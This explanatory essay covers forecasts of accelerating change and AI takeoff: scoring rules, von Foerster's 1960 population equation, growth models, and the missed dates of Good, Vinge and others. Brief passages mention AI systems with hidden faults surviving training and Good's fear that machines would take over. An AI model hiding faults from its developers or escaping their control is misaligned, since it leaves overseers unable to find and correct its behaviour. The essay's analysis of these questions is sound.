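# Forecasts of accelerating technological change and the dispute over how confident to be about AI takeoff

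## What forecasts of accelerating change claim and how they are scored

Accelerating change is the idea that technological progress gets faster over time. In 1910 the architect Daniel Burnham was already telling a town planning conference in London that the pace of development had "immensely accelerated", and that the next two generations would achieve results that would stagger his own. Since 1960, scientists, futurists and AI researchers have gone further. They forecast that the acceleration will lead to a transformative point, and many of them give a date for it. In most recent forecasts, that point is the arrival of artificial intelligence (AI) that matches people at nearly all mental work. The field calls the period in which AI goes from that level to far beyond it "takeoff".

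Critics have long called these forecasts overconfident. Others now say that experts and forecasting panels have been too cautious, underestimating how much would change and how soon. Either complaint is hard to assess without knowing what a given forecaster claimed and what would have counted as being right.

### Three claims that travel together

A forecaster may claim that progress is accelerating, that a transformative point will come by some date, or that the passage through that point will be fast. People in the field call the second claim a timeline and use "takeoff speed" for the third. Burnham believed in acceleration but gave no dates. Someone can expect human-level AI in 2028 and think the next stage will take thirty years, or expect it in 2090 and think the next stage will take a month.

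Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected to the habit of blending such ideas under the one word "singularity", futurism's name for a point after which change is too fast to foresee. He sorted the talk into schools and separated a modest core claim from a strong claim in each:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Human intuition about change is linear, so people underrate what is coming | Technology follows curves smooth enough to date inventions by |
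| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future far stranger | Nobody can predict anything beyond that point |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can design minds smarter still | The loop runs away, each improvement setting off more than one other of similar size |

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, some forecasters might describe the machines of 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of components on a computer chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI. They would be assuming that the future stays predictable and that the new minds do nothing to speed up chip design. A smooth curve could therefore fail, or hold for decades, without settling whether an intelligence explosion will occur.

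In practice, too, a forecaster can have cautious timelines and still expect a fast takeoff. The Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord define the speed of takeoff by the time between the first AI of nearly human level and one that far exceeds people in almost all areas. They also offer a second endpoint, a world in which AI does almost all productive work, and the choice between such definitions has itself caused disputes. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group with its own mathematical model of AI progress. In January 2026 he expected an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would keep in preference to all its human software engineers, to arrive about a year and a half later than the model predicted. But he expected an AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task a year and a half earlier than the model predicted. He thought the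 model made takeoff too slow because it left out some kinds of automation, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

### Exponential growth

Most of these forecasts rest on a growth curve, usually an exponential one, in which a quantity grows by a constant percentage each year. For example, a quantity that starts at 100 and grows by about 7.2% a year doubles every ten years and reaches 1,600 after forty. It adds 100 in the first decade and 800 in the fourth. Someone who expected every decade to add as much as the first would forecast 500 for year forty, less than a third of the actual figure.

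No year on such a curve is special, so a forecaster who announces that human-level AI will come in year forty is relying on a separate judgment that 1,600 is the amount needed. If that amount is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by only one doubling, or ten years. An error in the doubling time can move the date further. If the quantity doubles every fifteen years instead of every ten, it reaches 1,600 in year sixty.

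In hyperbolic growth, by contrast, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger. Successive doublings might take ten years, then five, then two and a half. The formula reaches infinity at a fixed date, which in this example is year twenty.

### What counts as being right

Scoring a forecast starts with resolution criteria, which are rules written in advance for deciding whether the event has happened. "Transformative AI by 2030" has none. The definition of an Automated Coder is much better but still awkward to apply. A company is unlikely to test whether it would rather keep its engineers or its AI, so a judge would have to infer which it would choose.

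The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) graded an earlier prediction about how prominent AI would become in the public mind. By the survey the group had chosen as its measure, this was its biggest error. The group wondered whether it should have picked a better measure, because AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. They may well be right, but the error should still count, because forecasters who could change the measure after seeing the result could avoid ever recording an error.

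The same update clarifies that the group's dates are now conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. The group's earlier documents had implied an allowance for deliberate slowdowns, though some authors were assuming there would be none. Under the new condition, if governments or companies hold AI back on purpose, a date that passes without the event no longer clearly counts as a wrong forecast.

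Scoring a forecast also requires choosing which date to score. Imagine a forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the other 45% spread over later years and never. Her modal year, the most likely one, is 2027. Her median, the date by which she thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened, falls in 2030. She could honestly give either as her date, though she thinks there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen in 2027.

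Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post that accompanied the launch, explained that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept the story in 2027 because that was still his modal year and changing it would have been inconvenient. By January 2026, several newspapers were reporting that the group had retreated from its forecast. According to the AI Futures Project, the Washington Post compared Kokotajlo's old mode with his new median of about 2030, which gives a delay of three years, although his median had moved by only about two years. The group said that it had never been confident of 2027, but conceded that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

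### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the things she calls 70% likely happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, applied this check to 85 rain forecasts at the United States Weather Bureau. It rained 7% of the time when the forecasters put the chance of rain below 20%, and half the time when they put it at 80% or more. They could tell wetter days from drier ones, but they were far too confident when they thought rain was very likely.

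Calibration is not enough by itself, because someone who gives the long-run frequency of rain every single day is well calibrated and not much use. Brier's score takes in both faults. In the form most people now use, one takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's original version adds the same squared error for the event not happening, which doubles every number.) Here are two forecasters, one of whom gives an event 80% and the other 20%:

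| Forecast | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| 20% | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

On Brier's score, where lower is better, a forecast of 50% gets 0.25 whether or not the event happens. On a single event, the forecaster who leaned the right way scores much better, but that may have been luck. Over a hundred such events, of which eighty happen, a forecaster who says 80% each time averages 0.16 and one who says 20% averages 0.52. The first forecaster could not have improved her score by exaggerating her confidence. If she had said 100% every time, she would have scored a full point on each of the twenty misses, for a worse average of 0.20. Brier wanted a score with this property, under which a forecaster who gives only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself".

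Brier advised forecasters with no skill to state how often it rains in the place and season in question. There is no such frequency for an AI takeoff, and a forecast of one resolves at most once. People can score a larger number of smaller predictions along the way, such as test results, revenues and dates for particular abilities, but they then have to argue about how far skill at those carries over to forecasting a takeoff.

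### Two ways to be badly confident

Overcaution and overconfidence are separate errors rather than opposites. A forecaster is overcautious if they give rapid change too low a probability or too late a date, and overconfident if they are too certain of any forecast, whether it predicts fast or slow change. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy found that psychologists use "overconfidence" in three senses: overrating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and excessive precision in one's beliefs. The third sense is the one at issue here.

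Suppose the evidence warrants a 15% chance of a fast takeoff. Someone who says 95% is overconfident, but someone who says 1% is both overcautious and overconfident, because they are 99% sure that a fast takeoff won't happen when the evidence warrants only 85% confidence. Someone who spreads their probability for human-level AI thinly over the next two centuries may be overcautious without being overconfident.

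In 2015, Scott Alexander argued against extreme confidence in forecasts about AI on his blog Slate Star Codex. Readers had complained that an online calculator of AI risk wouldn't let them put the probability of dangerous superintelligence within a century below 0.01%. One put the chance of even human-level AI this century at one in a million or less. Alexander cited experiments with true-or-false quiz questions, in which people who said they were 99% sure were wrong about 20% of the time, and people who claimed one-in-a-million certainty were wrong about 5% of the time. He made an exception for cases like a lottery, where a known mechanism justifies a tiny probability. Without such a mechanism, he argued, the chance of having misunderstood the problem is much larger than the calculated probability.

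Practised forecasters are probably less overconfident than quiz answers suggest. In one multi-year geopolitical forecasting competition, overconfidence was only about 3%, and training and teamwork together reduced it to 1%. But those forecasters worked on questions that resolved. Alexander's argument still holds for one-off questions with no track record, such as takeoff. The Brier score barely distinguishes between very low probabilities. If the event happens, a forecast of 1% scores 0.98 and a forecast of one in a million scores just under 1.

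Modesty about one's own reasoning can therefore raise or lower a forecast. It would lead Alexander's commenter to raise the odds of advanced AI. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group's model gave an Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but one author thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

A failed date needs the same care, because a forecaster who gave an event a 30% chance expected a 70% chance that it would not happen. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally, one who gave the event 30% and one who gave it 5%, and the date passes without the event. By Bayes' rule, the reader's trust in the first forecaster should fall from 50% to 42%, so the miss is only weak evidence against them. If the event had happened, that trust would have risen to 86%. Repeated misses are stronger evidence, since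 five independent events with a 30% chance each would all fail only 17% of the time. A forecaster who never gave a probability for the date cannot later claim that it was a long shot.

### Why takeoff speed matters for planning

Takeoff speed determines how much time people have to notice and correct mistakes. A company that finds its system misbehaving can study the fault and retrain the system if a far more capable one is three years away, but probably not if it is three weeks away.

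Cotton-Barratt and Ord count a takeoff as fast if it lasts days, weeks or months, and slow if it lasts years or decades. They argue that during a slow takeoff, safety researchers would learn what kind of system they had to make safe, and public alarm might multiply the work on the problem, perhaps by hundreds of times. They conclude that people should steer towards a slow takeoff where they can. But they recommend that today's safety researchers prepare mainly for a fast one, because in that case hardly anyone else will have time to help. A researcher may therefore plan for a fast takeoff without predicting one.

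OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023, made a similar case for a gradual transition that gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, added that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was a short timeline with a slow takeoff. On this view, starting early leaves less spare computing power for a new system to exploit all at once. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* defends accepting less time before takeoff in exchange for a slower takeoff, arguing that a year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it.

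The trade depends on the extra time bringing warnings. Some safety researchers doubt it will, because developers have strong commercial reasons to train away faults visible to customers and may leave hidden ones in place.

By late 2026 the argument had turned to how long a slowdown would need to be. Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers, but that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could now greatly reduce the risk. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Lifland (2026) replied a day later, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part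 2”*, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because that is far longer than the American lead over China, he thought it would probably require an international agreement.

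## The 1960 population equation that pointed to November 2026

The oldest of these dated forecasts was about human population, not computers. In *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity in late 2026, and the paper's title gave the exact date, Friday 13 November. That date has now passed, and there are a little over 8 billion people on Earth.

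The equation is still relevant apart from its predicted date because economists found much the same curve in the growth of world output. Some people expect AI to return the world to that curve.

### From an equation to a date

The simplest population model assumes that each person adds the same average number of people per year, after subtracting deaths, regardless of the population's size. That gives exponential growth, which never reaches infinity. Biologists usually also allow for crowding. As fruit flies fill a milk bottle, each fly adds less to the total and the population levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people might be different because they communicate. A larger population can form more effective coalitions against the hazards of nature, so the growth rate could rise with the number of people.

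Let N be the number of people and t the year, and suppose that the growth rate is a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants. Multiplying the growth rate by N gives the number of people added per year:

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

The solution takes four steps:

1. Collect everything involving N on one side: N^(−1 − 1/k) dN = a₀ dt.
2. Integrate both sides: −kN^(−1/k) = a₀t + C, where C is a constant.
3. Write C as −a₀t₀, which turns the equation into kN^(−1/k) = a₀(t₀ − t).
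4. Solve for N: N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where K stands for (k/a₀)^k.

As t approaches t₀, the denominator shrinks towards zero and N goes to infinity. When k is 1, the population doubles whenever the time left halves. Shendruk (2026) calculated in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

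Von Foerster and colleagues fitted the equation to 24 population estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit put t₀ at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, with K at 179 billion and k at 0.990. The curve typically differed from the data by about 7%. In 1960, t₀ was 66.87 years away. Raising 66.87 to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives a population of 2.8 billion. The curve's growth rate at any time is k divided by the years left until t₀.

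| Year | Years left | Population on the curve | Growth rate on the curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.87 | 2.8 billion | 1.5% | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 36.87 | 5.0 billion | 2.7% | 5.3 billion |
| 2020 | 6.87 | 27 billion | 14% | 7.8 billion |
| Mid-2023 | 3.37 | 54 billion | 29% | 8.06 billion |

The authors remarked that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence of his day, and Napoleon to within 30. They themselves had to extend the curve only 4% beyond their last data point. But the population had to double infinitely many times within that extension, after doubling fewer than five times on their curve in the previous nineteen centuries.

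### How seriously they meant it

The exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. In a study of economic growth, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), the economic researcher David Roodman suspects that von Foerster and his co-authors chose the date informally and then fitted the other two constants around it. The 1960 paper also playfully extends the curve backwards, which puts the first human, a lone "Adam", 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

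According to TIME's news report on the paper, *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, von Foerster was using the equation to argue for population control and did not really believe in an infinite population. Rocha (2026), who had discussed the paper with him, remembers the same intention in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*. Von Foerster and colleagues wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. It would have to cut the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult, and mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one suggestion.

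The forecast in the paper's subtitle was also conditional. The population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". It did not keep growing that way, so the missed date is weak evidence against the authors' judgment. They did make one firm prediction, that food production would keep up with the population for at least three more generations. Many of their contemporaries expected famine, but the prediction has been right so far.

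### What broke the pattern

For three decades the curve did well. In September 1987 *Science* ran an item headed "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which the systems scientist Umpleby lists on his website among the responses to the paper. The population was ahead of the curve even in 1994, halfway to the date, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

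By then, population growth had been slowing for a quarter of a century. The growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved, as Roodman notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020). To stay on the curve, it would have had to keep rising, to 2.7% by 1990. Total population was above the curve in the 1960s and took decades to fall back to it, so the slowdown was visible much earlier in the growth rate. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s.

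Population growth slowed because people had fewer children, not because of death rates. The average woman had about 5.3 children in 1963 and has about 2.2 now, according to James's *In 1963, the average woman on had about 5.3 children* (2026). The United Nations expects that around 2050 the number will fall below the replacement level, which is just enough to maintain a population. A newer analysis, reported in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026), suggests it probably already has.

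Cohen objects that von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing smaller families. This is a little harsh, because the paper called for smaller families, but its authors thought governments would have to push people into having them. The curve was also bound to fail for biological reasons. The 14% growth it predicted for 2020 would have required more than half of all women of childbearing age to give birth that year.

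### From numbers of people to ideas

Von Foerster's "coalitions" were a vague explanation for two thousand years of acceleration. Economists offered a more definite one, that people have ideas and ideas can be shared. Only one farmer can use a plough at a time, but any number can use its design. In the same year as the *Science* paper, the economist Simon Kuznets pointed out that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries benefit everyone.

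Michael Kremer built this into a model of population in 1993. He assumed that technology limits how many people the land can feed and that the population grows to that limit, so better technology means proportionally more people. He also assumed that each person has the same small chance of a useful discovery, so doubling the population doubles the percentage rate at which technology improves. These assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1. Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates going back a million years. He also compared regions that had long been cut off from one another and found faster technological change in those that had started with more people.

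The fit breaks down in the last couple of centuries, once people reach an income at which more wealth no longer leads them to have more children. Kremer adjusted the model to allow for that. A commenter on the forum copy of *Modeling the human trajectory* did not find the breakdown puzzling, because models of the early growth of anything tend to stop working at some point.

Robin Hanson, an economist, interpreted the long record differently in 2000. He modeled world output over two million years as a sum of exponential terms, each with its own fixed doubling time. A fast-growing term starts out too small to notice and eventually overtakes the slower ones. These takeovers correspond to the rise of toolmaking, farming and industry. Hanson used the spacing of the earlier terms to project another, whose doubling time, in Roodman's summary, would be measured in days. Long stretches of steady growth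 are normal in this model, so the slowdown since the 1960s is much weaker evidence against it than against a single hyperbola. But a projection from so few transitions could easily be wrong about when or whether the next one will come.

### Roodman's randomised curve and the year 2047

Roodman went back to the hyperbola but applied it to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He thought output indicated a society's capacity to innovate better than population did. His main series rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to about $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars.

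Earlier researchers had fitted smooth curves. Roodman added random shocks at every moment, so that a plague or a lucky invention could shift the whole later path. He then simulated thousands of alternative histories. Some explode by 3000 BCE, while others still have not by 5000 CE. He had hoped the randomness would make infinity possible but avoidable.

It didn't. In his best fit, the growth rate varies with output to the power 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. This feedback is weaker than von Foerster's, in which each doubling of the population roughly doubled the growth rate, but any power above zero produces growth to infinity by a finite date. For a path starting from 2019 output, the median date of explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The estimated chance of no explosion at all is about 1 in 10^69.

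Roodman doesn't believe a number like that, and nobody should. His calculation includes the random shocks and the uncertainty in the fitted constants, but it leaves out the chance that the equation is wrong. His own checks suggest it is. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data and compared its simulations with what happened. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulated paths, which suggests that the industrial revolution broke from the earlier trend. The four most recent figures, all since 1990, were low compared with the simulations. If the model were right, the results would scatter evenly, with no runs of highs or lows.

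Roodman takes the explosion as a sign of instability. In one version of the model, production uses up natural resources, and output shoots up and then collapses. He concludes that the range of possible futures is wide, and that if the long-run pattern continues, AI is the most plausible way for that to happen.

### Thin data and too many causes

The long-run curves rely on weak evidence about the distant past. Roodman's output figure for 10,000 BCE is an estimated population of 4 million multiplied by $400 per person, a standard allowance for bare subsistence. Most people lived close to that level before 1800, so output estimates for those millennia mostly reflect population estimates. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures many researchers use, joked that they had occasionally pulled their numbers out of the sky.

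This uncertainty can change whether a formula appears to fit. Von Foerster's formula gives about 95 million people for the year 1, but *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) cites an estimate of roughly 300 million. A gap that large at even one of the 24 points would have pushed the typical error well above 7%, so the 1960 paper must have used a much lower estimate. If the higher estimate is used, the curve is far too steep before modern times.

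In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Yakovenko comes to a similar view from current data. Yakovenko plotted 1 divided by the population instead of the population itself. On that plot, a hyperbola with k equal to 1 is a straight line that reaches zero on the date when the population would become infinite. The data follow such a line only from about 1700 to 2000, and that line would reach zero in 2030. Growth also accelerated before 1700, but along a much slower curve, and before about 3000 BCE it was close to exponential. On this evidence, von Foerster mistook a pattern that lasted three centuries for one that lasted twenty.

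Since 2000 the population data have bent away from the line. Yakovenko fits the bend with a formula that replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko's peak already looks too low. The population was 8.06 billion in mid-2023, so it needed to grow only 2.1% to reach his peak. He allowed seven years for that, but at the recent rate of around 1% a year it would take little more than two. Yakovenko accepts that the peak may come a decade or two late and thinks his main findings would still hold. But he chose the shape of the peak because it fitted the data, then extrapolated from it much as von Foerster did from his equation.

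A good fit also doesn't show what caused the growth, because three different explanations lead to nearly the same equation. Von Foerster explained the hyperbola by communication and Kremer by ideas. Yakovenko explains the modern part of it by fossil fuels, because carbon dioxide in the air rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. Kremer's explanation requires that population stayed near the limit set by technology through most of history, which is very hard to show for the whole world over thousands of years.

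A good fit also doesn't settle the date. Johansen and Sornette could fit the population data up to 2000 reasonably well with the infinity placed in 2030, 2040 or 2050. They estimated 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and the economy, and took that date to mark a change of regime. There is a mathematical reason to read it that way. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's hyperbola as an approximation to a more general growth equation, valid only while the feedback is weak. The approximation fails near the date of infinity because the feedback is strong there.

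Roodman has a good reply to the charge of mere curve-fitting. Robert Solow's standard model of economic growth avoids infinity because technology in it improves at a fixed rate, whatever a society spends on research. If technology instead responds to investment, as factories and skills already do in the model, steady growth almost never occurs and explosion becomes the usual result. Solow found such results hard to take seriously, saying it was one thing for a quantity to pass any limit eventually and another for it to do so "before Christmas". But Roodman is right that economists get steady growth out of these models mainly by assuming it. His argument shows that the feedback is plausible in theory, though it can't show that it is strong enough today to overcome whatever has kept growth steady in rich countries. In the United States, output per person has risen by about 1.7% a year since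 1820.

### Whether machines could restore the feedback

If Kremer was right about the cause, more output used to support more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output again. Falling birth rates broke the first link in this loop. Richer societies put their extra output into machines instead of children, and machines such as looms and lorries raise output but don't produce ideas. AI that could do research would restore the loop. Its owners could spend the proceeds of a discovery on computers to run more copies of the AI, without waiting twenty years for each new researcher to grow up.

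Roodman gives an example in which every input can grow with output. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit a year. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. With four times as much to reinvest, each input then grows from two units to six, and output rises to 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. If technology had stayed constant, growth would not have accelerated this way.

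Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that technology and output double together, that the first doubling takes ten years, and that each further doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before. With a fixed number of researchers, progress slows, and the next two doublings take 15 and 22.5 years. If the number of AI researchers doubles along with output, the next two take 7.5 and about 5.6 years, and infinitely many doublings fit within forty years. But if each doubling needs 2.5 times as much research, each takes longer than the last even though the number of AI researchers keeps doubling.

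The argument also needs AI to replace researchers almost completely. If an essential part of the work still requires people, or experiments that can't be sped up, that part will increasingly limit progress, however many copies are running. And if Yakovenko is right that cheap energy drove the acceleration after 1700, more minds might not restore it unless the power supply grew as well. Economists have since looked for signs of such an explosion in growth statistics, and AI forecasters have built a similar loop into models of AI research. Roodman doesn't expect output to become literally infinite, because inventions take time to spread, but he thinks it could still become enormous.

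## Good, Vinge and the early dated predictions of machine superintelligence

Kremer's feedback loop depends on people, whose ideas allow the population to grow and produce more ideas. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described a loop that could run without people, because machines would design their own successors. Good had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, and in 1960 he evaluated an early neural network for IBM. He thought the loop would probably start before 2000. In 1993 the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made a similar argument but predicted a later range of dates, which has not yet ended.

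### Good's argument, step by step

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early. The famous part of the paper is a single paragraph, which makes five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
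3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. People would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the paragraph often drop the condition in step 5.

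Step 3 follows from the first two, but step 4 also depends on how the size of the gains changes from one machine to the next. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability and builds a successor that scores 120. If each further gain is half the size of the last, the next machines score 130 and 135, and none ever reaches 140. If each gain is one and a half times the last, they score 150 and 195, and the gains keep growing. Good's paragraph gives no reason to expect the second pattern, so "unquestionably" is too strong. Step 1 is stronger than his argument requires, because a machine that was superhuman at designing machines and poor at everything else could still start the loop.

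Good also explained why anyone would build a machine more intelligent than a human. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He had already sketched the reasoning in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He argued that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby but only the last million involved human forms, so perhaps the main problem was to build a machine with the potential of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a baby would cost many times more, and one with the potential of a baby Newton only a little more again. Its makers could then educate it, teach it how it was built and ask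 it to design a larger and cheaper machine.

### The dates that passed

In 1962 Good offered 1978 as a date for machine superintelligence, "for what it is worth". Three years later he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. No AI had met his definition by December 2026, so the second forecast was at least 26 years too early.

Good was better at foreseeing what the machines would be like. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are very large neural networks. In 1962 he wrote that if machine intelligence hit a ceiling, people might have to make do with machines that were wonderfully useful for finding information, and that translated languages and wrote music and poetry at great speed but mostly without inspiration. That is a fair description of the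 chatbots of 2023, though Good thought the odds were against a ceiling.

I. J. Good also chose a poor indicator of progress toward ultraintelligence. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *When Will AI Be Created?*, he wrote in 1976 that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring ultraintelligence "within an ace". IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 with methods that were of little use outside chess.

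Others were less cautious about dates. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1970 the magazine *Life* reported that Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected a machine as intelligent as an average person between 1973 and 1978. Minsky later insisted that the reporter had misquoted him.

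Good came to doubt that the explosion would be welcome, though he didn't withdraw his argument that it would happen. In a biographical note for an award in 1998, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

### Vinge's window

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, named four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, human-computer interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Having several routes made him more confident. But by his own account the first three depended largely on better hardware, so they could easily fail together.

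Computer hardware had improved steadily for decades, and at a 1992 workshop that Vinge cites, most participants expected it to match the raw power of the brain between 2002 and 2032. Vinge thought the software would be tricky, so thinking machines would probably have to wait for hardware substantially more powerful than the brain. His argument then resembles Good's. Progress would be much faster once greater-than-human intelligence drove it, and would include the creation of still greater intelligences in even less time. Vinge called this event the singularity because existing models of the world would have to be discarded. He didn't think governments could prevent it, since any country that banned such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first.

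A colleague had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had already been making thirty-year claims for thirty years, so he gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." That window has four years left. His abstract makes a bolder claim, that the technology to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, by 2023, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. A strict reader could already consider that prediction late.

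Vinge also described what would happen if his prediction failed, which few forecasters do. Hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because engineers couldn't automate increasingly complex design work, and the very powerful machines they had built would never wake up. Something like this began in 2004, when, according to MIRI's essay, processors largely stopped getting faster at sequential steps, but chipmakers turned to parallel processing and a dollar kept buying more computation. By then Vinge was less sure of the argument from hardware. In notes to a 2003 reprint, he accepted that sufficient hardware might arrive without the software to match, and Vinge (2005) presented the singularity as one scenario among several.

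When the window closes, it may be hard to judge whether Vinge's prediction came true, because he never defined greater-than-human intelligence. He thought someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test, so on a loose reading of his third route, a scientist with a 2026 AI system is superhuman now. The runaway he considered essential should be easier to recognise, and it hasn't happened.

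### How each forecaster expressed doubt

| Forecast | Date | Stated confidence | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | 1978 | A guess | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | By 2000 | More probable than not | Missed |
| Simon, 1965 | By 1985 | None given | Missed |
| Minsky, 1970, as reported | 1973 to 1978 | None given | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Surprised if outside the range | Still open |

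Good's phrase could mean 51%, which would give his missed forecast a Brier penalty of 0.26, or 95%, which would give it 0.90. The phrase also doesn't show whether he thought the next most likely outcome was 2010 or never. Vinge gave both an earliest and a latest date, so his forecast could be wrong in either direction, and the event did not come before the earliest date. But "surprised" is no easier to convert to a probability than Good's phrase.

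Suppose Vinge's 1993 forecast meant a 5% chance of a singularity before 2005, a 5% chance after 2030, and a 90% chance spread evenly over the years between. The 22 years from 2005 to 2026 would account for about 76 of those 90 percentage points. Since no singularity has occurred, anyone who held that view in 1993 should by now have lowered the chance of one by 2030 from 95% to about 73%, before considering progress in AI.

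### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for patterns in a much larger collection of predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled it for MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, by searching the literature. It contained 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for roughly human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the forecaster's 50% date if there was one, and the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. This made the predictions comparable but sometimes changed their meaning. Under his rule Vinge's window becomes 2017, so a forecast that is still open counts as failed. AI Impacts (2015), a project that studies AI forecasting and re-analysed the data, noted that people who say "in about 100 years" and people who say "within about 100 years"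 probably mean much the same, but the midpoint rule could place their predictions fifty years apart.

Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. One popular explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but too distant for anyone to prove it wrong during their career. The 15 predictions that had failed by 2012 were bunched in a similar way.

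This is weaker support than it seems for the old joke that AI is always twenty years away, since nearly two thirds of the predictions fell outside the range. AI Impacts also notes that most forecasters in the set made their predictions within twenty years of one another, so the data can't show much about whether the predicted date recedes from one generation to the next. The comparison with failed predictions is also biased. A forecast made in 1970 for 2050 could not have failed by 2012, so long-range forecasts are bound to be scarce among the failures.

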